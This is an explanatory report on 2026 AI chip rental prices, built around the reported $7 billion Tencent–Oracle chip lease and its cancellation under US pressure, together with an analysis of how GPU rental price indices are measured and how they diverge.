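# AI chip prices in 2026 and the Tencent–Oracle lease

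## What was the Tencent–Oracle lease, and what became of it?

On 1 October 2026 the Financial Times (FT) reported that Tencent, the Chinese internet company that runs WeChat, had leased about 100,000 advanced AI chips from Oracle, an American software and cloud company. The lease was to run for five years and cost about $7 billion. On 4 November the FT reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease after US officials raised concerns.

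The reported terms come to about $1.60 per chip per hour, which is oddly low given that AI chip prices were climbing in 2026. Downing (2026) analyzed the deal for the news site Tom's Hardware in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. The article presented the deal as one that Tencent got "despite climbing prices", but put the hourly cost 43% below the standard rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip that dates from 2022. Owners of scarce goods don't usually rent out 100,000 of them at such a discount, so either Tencent got a bargain or the comparison leaves something out.

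### Chips, clouds and GPU-hours

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video game images, but the same design suits the arithmetic of AI. Developers now use GPUs to train most AI models (fit them to data) and to run them afterwards. An AI chip is a data-centre GPU or an equivalent processor.

Nvidia makes most of these chips and has brought them out in generations:

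- The A100, from 2020, is the oldest that matters for 2026 prices.
- Hopper came next and includes the H100 and the H200.
- Blackwell followed Hopper and includes the B200, the B300 and the GB300, which packages Blackwell GPUs together with an Nvidia central processor.

Each generation of chips is much faster than the last, so it is hard to judge computing power from the number of chips without knowing which chips they are.

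A company that wants to use GPUs can buy or rent them. A buyer pays for the hardware upfront, finds a building with enough electricity and cooling, and bears the loss if newer chips make the old ones less valuable. If the company rents, a cloud provider takes on most of that, and the company uses the machines over a network, possibly from another continent. Oracle has provided GPUs this way at very large scale to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It planned to spend around $40 billion on Nvidia chips for a data centre in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI would use, according to Reuters' *Oracle to buy $40 billion of Nvidia chips* (2025), citing the FT.

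Rents are quoted per GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. 100,000 chips running without a break for five years supply about 4.4 billion GPU-hours.

Most rented AI chips come from two kinds of company. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are the largest general cloud companies, and they offer storage, databases and many other services alongside AI chips. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, mainly rent out AI chips.

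Oracle is harder to classify. It grew by selling databases and business software, and SemiAnalysis' *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* ranks it second in the world, behind the German firm SAP, in software that large companies use to run their finances and supply chains. Its co-founder Larry Ellison was openly sceptical of cloud computing in the 2000s, when Oracle was spending billions on acquisitions to compete with SAP. Oracle now runs a general cloud like the hyperscalers', but it has bet heavily on a few very large AI contracts and is borrowing to pay for part of the expansion.

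### The terms in the FT's account

Most of the known terms appear in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026), the technology site The Next Web's summary of the FT's article. In 2026, Tencent signed a five-year lease worth about $7 billion for about 100,000 advanced chips in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia, and was paying about 30% upfront. Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, calculated the upfront payment at roughly $2.1 billion, with the rest to follow over the five years. An upfront payment of that size is a substantial help to a cloud company that has to pay for hardware before it collects most of the rent.

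Dina and Patrizio describe the lease as Tencent's largest overseas lease with a US cloud provider. Other outlets called it the company's largest overseas lease of any kind. This discrepancy does not affect the price.

Several things that do bear on the price are missing:

- The chip model. Downing observed that neither company had named it, and Patrizio pointed out that Oracle's cloud offers AMD chips as well as Nvidia's, so even the manufacturer is uncertain. Many readers will have assumed Nvidia's latest. "Advanced AI chips" could cover that, or something a generation older.
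- The delivery schedule. Oracle might have handed over all 100,000 chips on the first day or brought them online in batches over a year or two. If the five years ran from a single start date, late batches would give Tencent fewer GPU-hours for the same money.
- What the $7 billion buys besides the chips. A lease can include storage, networking between the chips and technical support, or leave the customer to pay for some of these separately.
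- The date of signing. Prices moved during 2026, so a contract from February and one from September would call for different comparisons.

Tencent likely signed the lease in the first half of the year. The FT also reported that the lease payment had affected Tencent's free cash flow in the second quarter, according to a Thai-language summary on the news site RYT9 (2026). If so, Tencent had paid at least part of the money by the end of June and had presumably signed by then. According to Dina, Tencent's chief financial officer, John Lo, attributed the weak quarter to heavy spending on AI infrastructure and prepayments for computing power. That fits the FT's report, but the explanation is general, and Tencent may have been prepaying several suppliers.

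### How good is the sourcing?

Nearly all public information about the lease comes from the FT, whose October article relied on two people familiar with the matter, as RYT9 reported. *Tencent's $7bn Oracle chip lease* (Holloway, 2026) noted the same day that neither company had confirmed the deal, although the report was circulating widely. Dina added that The Next Web had not independently verified the report, and the companies still had not confirmed anything when Patrizio wrote on 9 October.

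The many articles that carry the same figures should count as one confirmation, from a newspaper that has a good record on this subject and had at least two sources. That is decent evidence that a deal of roughly this size existed, but weaker evidence for the exact numbers, which were all given as approximate. A deal for 90,000 chips at $7.4 billion could have been reported in much the same way, and would cost nearly a fifth more per chip.

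### Why the chips had to be outside China

Tencent could not buy these chips and install them in China because US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips directly, and China's government restricts their import because it wants Chinese firms to use Chinese ones. Stan (2026), in *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*, attributed the chips' absence from China to both governments' rules. Patrizio explained, however, that the US controls mainly cover the shipment and transfer of hardware. A Chinese company that logs in to a machine in a third country receives no shipment. The FT reported in October that US rules allowed overseas cloud leases of this kind.

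Chinese companies had been using this loophole for some time, including through Oracle. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented some of Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use inside the United States, and that the state-owned carrier China Telecom sought a similar arrangement with other cloud providers. ByteDance also accounted for nearly 75% of the 2025 sales of Nscale, a British cloud company, according to Dina, who cited Nscale's filings.

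Tencent already had an overseas supplier, Datasection, a Japanese neocloud that operated a data centre near Osaka. In December 2025 the FT reported that Tencent was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips there, as summarised in Benzinga's *Tencent Taps Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips Through Japan Cloud Deal* (2025). Datasection had contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with one large customer for a significant portion of its 15,000 Blackwell chips, according to the FT passage quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*. That customer was Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party.

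The Oracle lease was the same kind of arrangement, but with at least six times as many chips. The supplier was also different, since Oracle is an American company with a lot of other business that depends on the US government's goodwill. US officials could also raise their concerns directly with its management.

### The cancellation

Oracle seems to have cancelled the deal after US officials raised concerns about it with the company. The FT reported this on 4 November, again citing people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to its questions, according to the Reuters text in Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). A day later, TechNode's *Oracle reportedly cancels $7 billion Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure* (2026) relied on the same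 FT report and included the same caveat from Reuters.

The coverage describes officials raising concerns but mentions no formal order and no new regulation that made the lease illegal. If the coverage is complete, a contract that the rules permitted in October ended in November because the government disliked it, and the written rules were a poor guide to what Oracle could sell. Other cloud companies faced similar pressure that week. The FT had reported a day earlier that Nvidia was telling its cloud partners to cap their Chinese business.

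Tencent was under pressure from the Chinese side too. Senior officials from Guangdong, its home province, visited the company and urged it to support Chinese chips. Stan attributed this to pressure from Beijing, which is slightly imprecise because the visitors were provincial officials, though their request matches national policy. EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026) treated the visit and the American intervention as separate, and cited a single person familiar with the plan as its source for the visit. Since Oracle cancelled the lease, the American intervention appears to have been the cause. It is unclear whether the visit made Tencent less inclined to fight for the lease.

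News outlets differed on whether Oracle had cancelled a proposed lease or an agreed one. EconoTimes wrote of a "proposed" lease and a "plan" covering as many as 100,000 chips. TechNode called it an agreement. Business Standard used "proposed" in its subheading, but the Reuters report below it called the deal a contract and cited the FT's October report that Tencent had signed it.

Whether the lease was signed or only proposed matters to anyone using the $7 billion as evidence about chip prices. A signed contract with a prepayment shows a price that two large companies accepted, rather than a stage in their negotiations. The evidence clearly favors a signed contract, because the FT reported a signature in October and also traced an effect on Tencent's second-quarter cash flow, which a proposal could not have had. "Proposed" is probably loose wording for a signed lease that had delivered little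 or nothing so far.

It is not known whether Oracle had switched on any of the chips for Tencent before November, what will happen to the upfront payment, or who will get the chips instead. Oracle would presumably have to return at least part of the payment. The lease was cancelled for political reasons, and none of the coverage mentions price as a factor. The best available figure for what Tencent had agreed to pay is $7 billion.

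## How is the rental price of an AI chip measured?

AI chips have no single market price, so whether Tencent's $1.60 per GPU-hour was cheap depends on the comparison. Customers rent the same chip for an afternoon or for five years, and most keep their rates private. Several firms publish rental price indices, which combine many quotes, survey answers or transactions into one price per GPU-hour. In early December 2026, the B200's price ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 across four of these indices.

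### Three markets for the same chip

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the rental market into three segments by contract length. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps AI labs find chips to rent, so it sees some private deals.

Short-term rentals last less than three months. They include on-demand rental, which has a posted price, and spot rental, where the price changes and the provider can take the chip back. Much of this capacity is left over from longer contracts, though some providers, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialise in short-term rental. It suits customers whose jobs are brief or hard to predict, and those who need extra chips quickly. Customers in a hurry can pay a lot. In early 2026, customers were competing for spot B200s on Amazon's cloud at $14 an hour.

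Term contracts run from three months to about three years. The two sides negotiate them privately, and the hourly rate depends on the length, the start date and the prepayment. Smaller AI labs and companies built around AI products mostly rent for one to three years. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year price the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because ordinary companies rent for that term and the big labs do too when their own clusters are full.

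Long-term bulk leases run for four or five years, and AI labs are the main customers. One lease often covers a 50- or 100-megawatt cluster, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips. The labs influence the cluster's design and often rent bare machines and run their own software on them. The neocloud gets a customer for years and can borrow against the contract on good terms. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the lease and passes the chips on to a lab, because lenders trust the hyperscaler more. The two sides negotiate a price for the whole project, so outsiders have to work out an implied hourly rate from the total. Tencent's five-year lease is one of these bulk leases.

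Most rental spending goes to term contracts and bulk leases, whose prices are private. Public prices come mostly from short-term rentals.

### Why posted prices react late

A provider usually keeps the same on-demand price, often for a long time, while utilisation, the share of its chips that customers are renting, varies from day to day. The provider cuts the price if too many chips sit idle, and raises it if every chip is rented and it thinks customers would pay more. A chart of the posted price is therefore flat for long stretches, with sudden steps.

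Suppose a provider offers 1,000 H100s at $2.50 an hour each. Customers rent 700 of them in January, 850 in February and all 1,000 in March. Demand has risen by 43%, but the posted price hasn't changed. In April the provider, which has been turning customers away, raises the price to $3.00. Utilisation showed the rise in demand in February, two months before the price did.

Similarly, the typical posted price range for renting an H100 on demand did not change in the months before the chips sold out in early 2026. According to the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the range was $2.20 to $3.00 in every month from October 2025 to January 2026. From February there was no on-demand price because no chips were available.

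Utilisation is also limited as a measure of demand because it cannot go above 100%. Once a provider has no free chips, utilisation is the same whether ten customers are waiting or a thousand. The price of new term contracts is then more informative, since the seller can ask for more in each negotiation.

### How the main indices work

Three other companies besides SemiAnalysis publish GPU rental prices. Silicon Data, a New York firm, launched a daily H100 index in May 2025, which it described as the first of its kind (Silicon Data, 2025). Ornn builds financial markets for computing power, and its index covers several Nvidia chips, according to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market*. The newest of the three is Platts, the part of S&P Global that publishes benchmark prices for oil and other commodities, which launched its GPU prices on 1 December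 2026, according to 吳's (2026) *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*.

| Index | How the publisher arrives at the figure | Rentals covered |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, contract index | Monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers; gives the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile | One-year H100 contracts |
| SemiAnalysis, composite index | Hourly weighted mean of prices from clouds, marketplaces and aggregators; hyperscalers count for more | Mixed; includes contract surveys for the H100 only |
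| Silicon Data | Daily average of prices from rental platforms, after standardising different configurations | Spot |
| Ornn | Completed transactions, adjusted for differences in hardware | Spot |
| Platts | Daily assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 | On-demand and interruptible, separately |

SemiAnalysis' survey is the only one of these that targets a single contract length. Its prices assume that the customer pays 25% upfront. The firm checks the answers against transactions, including a few that it arranged itself. This check is useful because a neocloud answering a survey has some reason to quote high. In March 2026, the middle half of the reported prices for a one-year H100 contract ranged from $2.00 to $2.70, so two companies could pay rates a third apart for the same chip and period without either rate being unusual.

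The composite index stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026, while the middle of the one-year range rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35. Both series come from the same firm and describe the same chip. They probably diverged because the composite gives more weight to hyperscalers and relies heavily on providers' posted prices, which lag the market. SemiAnalysis says it picks sources whose prices tend to move, but the composite still barely changed over those six months.

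In its composite, SemiAnalysis blends survey data into the H100 series but computes the B200 series from scraped prices alone. Dividing the B200 price by the H100 price to find the premium for the newer chip would therefore mix two methods.

Silicon Data has the broadest inputs. At launch, its H100 index used 3.5 million data points a day from more than 30 sources, according to *A Price Index Could Clarify Opaque GPU Rental Costs for AI*. This volume limits the effect of typing errors and odd quotes, but listings don't show what customers paid, no matter how many are collected.

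Ornn's approach avoids that problem. Ornn and Intercontinental Exchange call Ornn's index the first "built exclusively from printed transactions", meaning completed and recorded ones (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). However, the transactions are at spot prices (FX News Group, *ICE, Ornn plan to launch GPU compute futures contracts*). Ornn's figures therefore reflect real payments for short-term rentals, but could miss a change in term contracts, where more of the money is.

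Platts publishes 16 prices a day, one for each combination of four chips, two types of service and two units. The units are the GPU-hour and a million output tokens, the fragments of text that a language model generates. Converting between them requires assuming how many tokens a chip produces in an hour, so the token price depends on the choice of model and software as well as on the rent. The prices are for the American market, as the name Platts US GPU Compute suggests, so they are an imperfect match for chips in Southeast Asia.

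### How an index can rise when no seller raises a price

An index of listings can only count chips that are still on offer. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft methodology, sets out the full calculation for one such index. The index would collect on-demand H100 quotes from 15 providers every hour, excluding hyperscalers, and take the mean. Each quote would have equal weight, except that no provider could account for more than 25% of the total.

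Imagine seven neoclouds with one listing each, at these prices:

$2.00, $2.20, $2.80, $3.00, $3.20, $3.40, $3.70

Suppose an index averages the rental prices of seven listed chips, and the mean is $2.90. When customers rent the two cheapest chips, those listings disappear, and the mean of the remaining five is $3.22. The index has risen by 11% although no seller has changed its price.

The draft's error checks would not catch this jump. One excludes a provider whose price moves more than 33% from its own previous price, but here no provider's price has moved. Another excludes providers whose prices are more than 60% away from the median, and none of these prices is that far away. When a quote is missing, the rules also reuse the provider's last quote for up to 24 hours, which would only delay the jump by a day.

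The rise is a sign of scarcity, because the cheapest H100 available to a new customer now costs $2.80 instead of $2.00. But an index of transactions would have recorded two rentals at $2.00 and $2.20, and could easily have fallen in the same hour.

SemiAnalysis tries to keep its composite from moving just because a source enters or leaves. For example, when a source misses an hour, the index keeps using that source's last price for a limited time. This makes the series smoother, but the index sometimes includes a price at which nobody can rent. Silicon Data describes a related effect in its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which tracks what customers pay for model output. If customers switch to more expensive models, the index rises even when no model's price has changed.

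### The H100 in October: $2.74 or $3.53?

In mid-October 2026, the median advertised on-demand rate for an H100 was 29% higher than an index of completed neocloud rentals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the index at $2.74 an hour on 16 October and the advertised rate at $3.53 for 12–18 October. The advertised rate was provisional because the week had not ended.

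Timing explains very little of the 79-cent difference. The transaction index had fallen 1.8%, or about five cents, over the previous week.

Weighting probably explains more of the gap. The transaction index gives more weight to larger rentals, while the advertised median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, so almost every provider counted once regardless of size. The two figures can therefore differ even if every customer pays the full posted price. For example, if one provider rents out 90 chips at $2.60 and another rents out 10 at $3.60, the average weighted by volume is $2.70, but the midpoint of the two listings is $3.10.

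Some customers presumably also negotiated discounts. SemiAnalysis warns there is no guarantee that anyone pays the posted price, and large customers have the most room to bargain. Cheap listings may also have sold out, as in the example above, so that the median was calculated from the more expensive ones. The advertised rates were all for on-demand rental, but EconoTimes does not give the length of the completed rentals. If some were for several months, they would tend to be cheaper.

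All of these would push the advertised price above the transaction price, and the published data don't show how much each contributes, so the 79-cent gap can't be treated as the average discount. The advertised $3.53 was the better guide for a company looking for an H100 that week without a negotiated contract, while $2.74 was closer to what neoclouds were earning.

### The B200 in December: $6.62 to $8.92

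The highest of the four B200 readings in early December was 35% ($2.30 an hour) above the lowest. This gap is harder to explain than the one in October, but some possible causes can account for much more of it than others.

A week's difference in timing would account for less than a quarter of the gap, even though prices were moving quickly. Silicon Data's B200 index moved 7.6% in the seven days to 21 November, when it stood at $6.94. At that pace, two readings a week apart would differ by about 50 cents.

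The choice of which providers to cover could account for the whole gap. Hyperscalers often charge much more than neoclouds. SemiAnalysis' composite gives hyperscalers extra weight, while CF Benchmarks' draft H100 index leaves them out. Suppose that neoclouds charged an average of $6.62 for a B200, and hyperscalers charged the $14 that some customers were paying Amazon in early 2026. An index that gave hyperscalers a weight of 31% would read about $8.90, while one that left them out would read $6.62. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that two careful publishers could get such different readings from the same prices.

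The rental price also depends on the type of service. A provider can withdraw interruptible capacity at short notice, so it normally costs less than on-demand capacity, which is why Platts prices the two separately. An index that blends them will fall between the two prices, depending on the mix. Hardware can add to the difference, because B200s with fast connections between them are worth more than the same chips without, and publishers adjust for this differently.

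A range of $6.62 to $8.92 fairly describes the B200 rental prices that different customers might have faced that week, and no single one of the four readings is the true price.

### Choosing and reading an index

The choice of index also affects who gets paid on futures contracts. CME Group, the exchange company that lists crude oil futures, announced futures on H100 and B200 rents, with each contract worth one month's rent for one chip. A neocloud could sell them to lock in its income, and an AI developer could buy them to cap its costs. Trading was due to start on 5 October 2026, subject to regulatory review, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*. It is unclear whether trading started on time.

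These contracts pay out in cash according to Silicon Data's indices, and CME and several trading firms own stakes in Silicon Data. Rival products use other indices. Intercontinental Exchange chose Ornn's index for its planned futures, and Nodal Exchange (2026) chose those of a data firm called Compute Desk. Helix's *NVIDIA H100 Hourly Perp (H100)*, a contract on a crypto trading platform, uses Squaretower's index. A gap like October's 79 cents comes to $577 per chip over a month of about 730 hours, so a contract that follows one index could poorly protect a company whose rents follow another.

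Three rules prevent most mistakes in reading these figures:

- Compare an index with its own past. Someone who took the highest B200 reading one week and the lowest the next would report a 26% crash that never happened. Even within one index, it is worth checking whether the publisher has changed its method or its sources. Platts' prices are too new to show a trend.
- Match the contract length. In October 2025 a one-year H100 contract cost $1.45 to $1.95 an hour, well below the on-demand range of $2.20 to $3.00. There is no fixed discount for converting one into the other. In the run-up to the planned futures launch, Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said that prices for future months were higher than current ones, which The Next Web interpreted as customers paying a premium to secure chips for longer.
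- Never mix list prices with transactions. A chart that used October's $2.74 as its starting point and an advertised rate as its end would show rents rising even if they had stayed flat.

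## How did rental prices move from late 2025 to November 2026?

AI chip rents fell for more than two years, levelled off in late 2025 and rose for most of 2026. Nebius, for example, raised its posted prices for Hopper and Blackwell chips by more than half between May and October. Tencent probably signed its lease in the first half of the year, while rents were climbing.

Chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices to win customers from each other. Phillips (2026) described this divergence in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, noting that people use both chip rents and token prices to gauge demand for AI.

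### Why people expected Hopper rents to fall

In 2025 most people who followed the market expected H100 rental prices to keep falling. In SemiAnalysis' survey, the midpoint price of a one-year H100 contract had fallen 44%, from $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. Carmen Li of Silicon Data said in a theCUBE interview, *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, that people had asked her why anyone needed a price index for something that would only get cheaper.

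The arrival of Blackwell seemed to guarantee that H100 rents would fall further. Suppose a B200 does three times as much work per hour as an H100 and rents for $4.50 an hour. A customer who can choose freely between the two will pay at most $1.50 an hour for the H100. If the B200's rent drops to $3.00 as more B200s reach the market, that limit falls to $1.00.

The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, questioned whether customers would keep paying for older GPUs, according to *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

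This reasoning is weak in assuming that customers can get a B200. If every B200 is taken, they can only rent an H100 or another old chip, or wait.

### H100 rents rose first, from December to March

The H100 was the first chip to get more expensive. Its rental price rose 10% on Silicon Data's index, from $2.00 an hour on 9 December to $2.20 on 6 January, while the A100 and B200 stayed flat, according to Spheron (2026), a GPU marketplace. *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market* (2026), a post on a GPU lender's blog, put H100 spot prices higher, at $2.71 in November and $3.12 in January. The post doesn't say which index it used, so the price levels aren't comparable, but both sources show a rise.

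Prices for one-year H100 contracts followed within weeks. They rose from $1.70 in October to $2.35 in March, passing $2 by late January, according to SemiAnalysis. The October and March figures are midpoints of the survey's range, but the January figure can't be, because that month's range was $1.50 to $2.05. Either prices jumped in the last days of January or SemiAnalysis was referring to the more expensive contracts.

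The midpoints alone rose more smoothly, by 17% from January to February, 13% from February to March and only 2% from March to April, when the range was $2.10 to $2.70. So most of the increase in one-year contract prices happened in about two months.

Many customers couldn't rent chips at any price that winter, so the market was tighter than prices alone suggest. SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 Hopper chips, and half had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some companies with clusters split them up and sublet the parts.

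### The B200's spring surge

B200 rents rose later than H100 rents but much faster. The B200 was cheap at the start of 2026. When it first appeared on Ornn's index in September 2025, it cost clearly more than the H200, but the gap shrank to 28 cents an hour by that November as new supply arrived.

Venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, cited an April Wall Street Journal report that Blackwell chips were renting for $4.08 an hour, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier. Later that month, the B200 reached $4.95 on Ornn's index, up 114% in about seven weeks from $2.31 in early March, according to another Tunguz post. Its price premium over the H200 had widened to $1.80.

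If the Journal's figures also came from Ornn, the price had dropped from $2.75 in mid-February to $2.31 in early March, and some of the surge was a recovery from that dip. Measured from mid-February, the rise would be 80%, which is still very large but depends less on starting from a low point.

Silicon Data's index showed a smaller rise than Ornn's 114%, from a much higher level. The B200 gained 24% in March, while the H100 barely moved, according to chris-gpu-rental.pages.dev's *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. The same page quotes Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, who wrote in June that the firm saw no "dramatic swings" in rents, only a modest upward trend, although the B200's 24% gain in one month was more than modest.

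The gap between the two indices can be estimated from Silicon Data's later figures. Its B200 index stood at $6.94 on 21 November, and its spot price for the chip had risen 28% since May. If these belong to the same series, the May price was about $5.40. Removing March's gain gives roughly $4.40 for the end of February, assuming April was flat. Ornn's index was close to half that at that point, but by late April it was within about 10% of Silicon Data's estimated May price.

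The two indices probably converged because cheap deals disappeared, which would raise Ornn's index of completed transactions more than Silicon Data's index of listings. In spring, Nebius charged $5.50 an hour for an on-demand B200 and $2.90 for a preemptible (interruptible) one. Ornn's early March price was below even the preemptible rate, and its late April price was close to the on-demand rate. A customer who had always paid for guaranteed access would have seen a much smaller increase than one who looked for spare capacity.

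### The H100's retreat and Baseten's renewal

Ornn's H100 rental price peaked at $2.94 on 25 May and then fell by between 3% and 9%, according to Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). Leodex is a weak source, and the "all-time high" it reports can only be the highest price in Ornn's short series, since H100s cost far more in 2023. But a small fall after a steep rise is plausible, and it would have left the price between about $2.68 and $2.85, well above its winter level.

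Customers with contracts were only beginning to face the spring increases. Tuhin Srivastava runs Baseten, a San Francisco company that hosts AI models for other businesses. He said in June that Baseten's cloud suppliers had given notice in May of a new B200 rate. According to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026), the price would rise 94%, from $2.63 to $5.10 an hour, when the contract came up for renewal in October. That would add about $22 million a year for every 1,000 chips running all year.

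The 94% figure compares the new rate with one Baseten had agreed to at some earlier date, very likely when B200s were cheap, so it doesn't measure how much rents rose over the summer. The new rate is more informative, because Baseten's suppliers set it a few weeks after Ornn's spot price had reached $4.95, and they evidently expected the price to hold until at least October. Tunguz had estimated that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days and had predicted a B200 price above $5 for the summer. A single customer's renewal is consistent with this but can't confirm it.

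### Posted prices at Nebius and other clouds

Nebius' price lists can be compared directly across 2026 because the company priced the same four chips on the same terms three times. Until the end of May, it charged $2.95 for an H100, $3.50 for an H200, $5.50 for a B200 and $6.10 for a B300. The B200 price had not changed since at least October 2025, while Ornn's B200 price had more than doubled. This is an extreme case of posted prices adjusting late.

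Nebius raised its on-demand prices by an average of 29% on 1 June, according to an email shared by an investor and reported in Stocktwits' *Nebius Stock Gets A Double Boost Overnight From Cloud Price Hike Buzz* (2026). Existing customers were exempt. gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Nebius GPU rental pricing* (2026) lists the new rates as $3.85 for the H100, $4.50 for the H200, $7.15 for the B200 and $7.85 for the B300.

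A second round followed on 1 October. Nebius announced it in mid-September, and the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* gave the old and new price of each chip:

- H100: $3.85 to $4.50, up 17%
- H200: $4.50 to $5.40, up 20%
- B200: $7.15 to $8.50, up 19%
- B300: $7.85 to $9.50, up 21%

Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* page showed all four new prices in late November. The two rounds together raised the rental price of every chip by 53% to 56%.

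Nebius' preemptible prices are much harder to follow. A preemptible B200 cost $3.95 in June and was listed "from $0.99" in November, but by then Nebius had switched to prices that can change as often as every 15 minutes. The $0.99 is the lowest possible rate, not what customers were typically paying.

Other neoclouds raised prices too. CoreWeave increased its rates by 20% in the spring and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Tunguz cited. The longer minimum may have mattered more to small customers than the higher rate. Hyperbolic, a smaller provider, more than doubled its H100 rate from $1.50, according to Spheron, a competitor.

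Among the hyperscalers, Amazon raised the list price of a machine with eight H200s by 15% early in the year, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, or from $4.33 to $4.98 per chip. *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market* calls this the first major change to cloud prices in 18 months. Hyperscalers had less need to raise their prices, since many already charged far more than the neoclouds. On 5 November, on-demand H200 listings ranged from $2.09 at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Microsoft, according to Sarı's (2026) *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks the posted prices of 75 providers.

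Sarı's medians suggest that the autumn increases were widespread. In early November the median on-demand price was $3.92 for an H100, $4.61 for an H200, $7.99 for a B200 and $9.32 for a B300. Akash Network (2026) gave medians for August that appear to come from the same index. Between August and November, the B200 rose 28%, the H100 and B300 about 16% each, and the H200 only 3%. The providers in the index change from month to month, so a small change for one chip could easily be due to the change in providers.

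The table collects the main changes. Each row compares a price only with an earlier price of the same kind.

| Chip | Type of price | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contract, midpoint | $1.70 (Oct 2025) | $2.40 (Apr 2026) | +41% |
| H100 | Nebius, on-demand | $2.95 (May 2026) | $4.50 (Oct 2026) | +53% |
| H200 | Nebius, on-demand | $3.50 (May 2026) | $5.40 (Oct 2026) | +54% |
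| B200 | Ornn, spot | $2.31 (early Mar 2026) | $4.95 (late Apr 2026) | +114% |
| B200 | Baseten's contract | $2.63 (before renewal) | $5.10 (from Oct 2026) | +94% |
| B200 | Nebius, on-demand | $5.50 (May 2026) | $8.50 (Oct 2026) | +55% |
| B300 | Nebius, on-demand | $6.10 (May 2026) | $9.50 (Oct 2026) | +56% |

Nebius raised prices on all its chips by nearly the same percentage, but spot prices diverged. In October, Andreessen Horowitz calculated from Ornn's data that rents had risen since January by about 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The H200 and H100 both belong to the Hopper generation, so a single figure for "Hopper rents" would hide the gap between them. Memory may explain part of that gap, since large models need a lot of it and an H200 has 141 gigabytes, compared with 80 for an H100.

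### Why longer contracts rose less

B200 rents kept rising from May to November, but they rose less for longer commitments. Silicon Data's spot price rose 28%, its 12-month contract price 22% and its 24-month contract price 14%, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

These percentages contain a rough forecast. A two-year contract covers the coming year and the year after, so its hourly price should be close to the average of what the two sides expect rents to be in each. If P1 is the price of a one-year contract and P2 the price of a two-year contract, the implied rent for the second year is:

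2 × P2 − P1

CFA UK, a professional body for investment analysts, calls this kind of rate a forward rate and says it comes from current contract prices, not from a forecast.

If both contracts cost $4.00 an hour in May, the one-year contract would cost $4.88 by November and the two-year contract $4.56, which implies $4.24 for the second year. The second-year rent would have risen 6%, compared with 22% for the first year. The starting prices make little difference. If the two-year contract had cost $3.60 in May, the second-year rent would have risen 4%.

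Buyers and sellers therefore seem to have treated most of the increase as temporary. They would trade at much higher prices for the next twelve months but had barely changed their view of the following year, perhaps because they expected new chips to relieve the shortage by then.

That doesn't mean they expected rents to fall. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) notes that the comparison gives no dollar prices, so it can't show whether a two-year contract was cheaper than spot rental in November. In April, some long contracts cost more than on-demand rental because companies were paying extra to secure future supply, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If two-year contracts still carried such a premium in May, their smaller price rise might only have reduced it.

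Several other things could produce the same pattern:

- Contracts may simply lag. If Tunguz's 90 days is right, November's contract prices reflected the spot market of August, and would have caught up later.
- Providers can tighten a long contract without raising its hourly price, for instance by asking for a larger prepayment. SemiAnalysis reported that neoclouds were doing this early in the year.
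- Different customers sign different contracts. If large companies with more bargaining power took most of the two-year deals, they may have held the price down.

The lag is the most serious of these alternatives, because it would make the calculation above meaningless. But if lag explained the pattern, contract prices would keep rising after November, and the early evidence is against that. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026). The B200 is a different chip, so lag could still explain some of the pattern.

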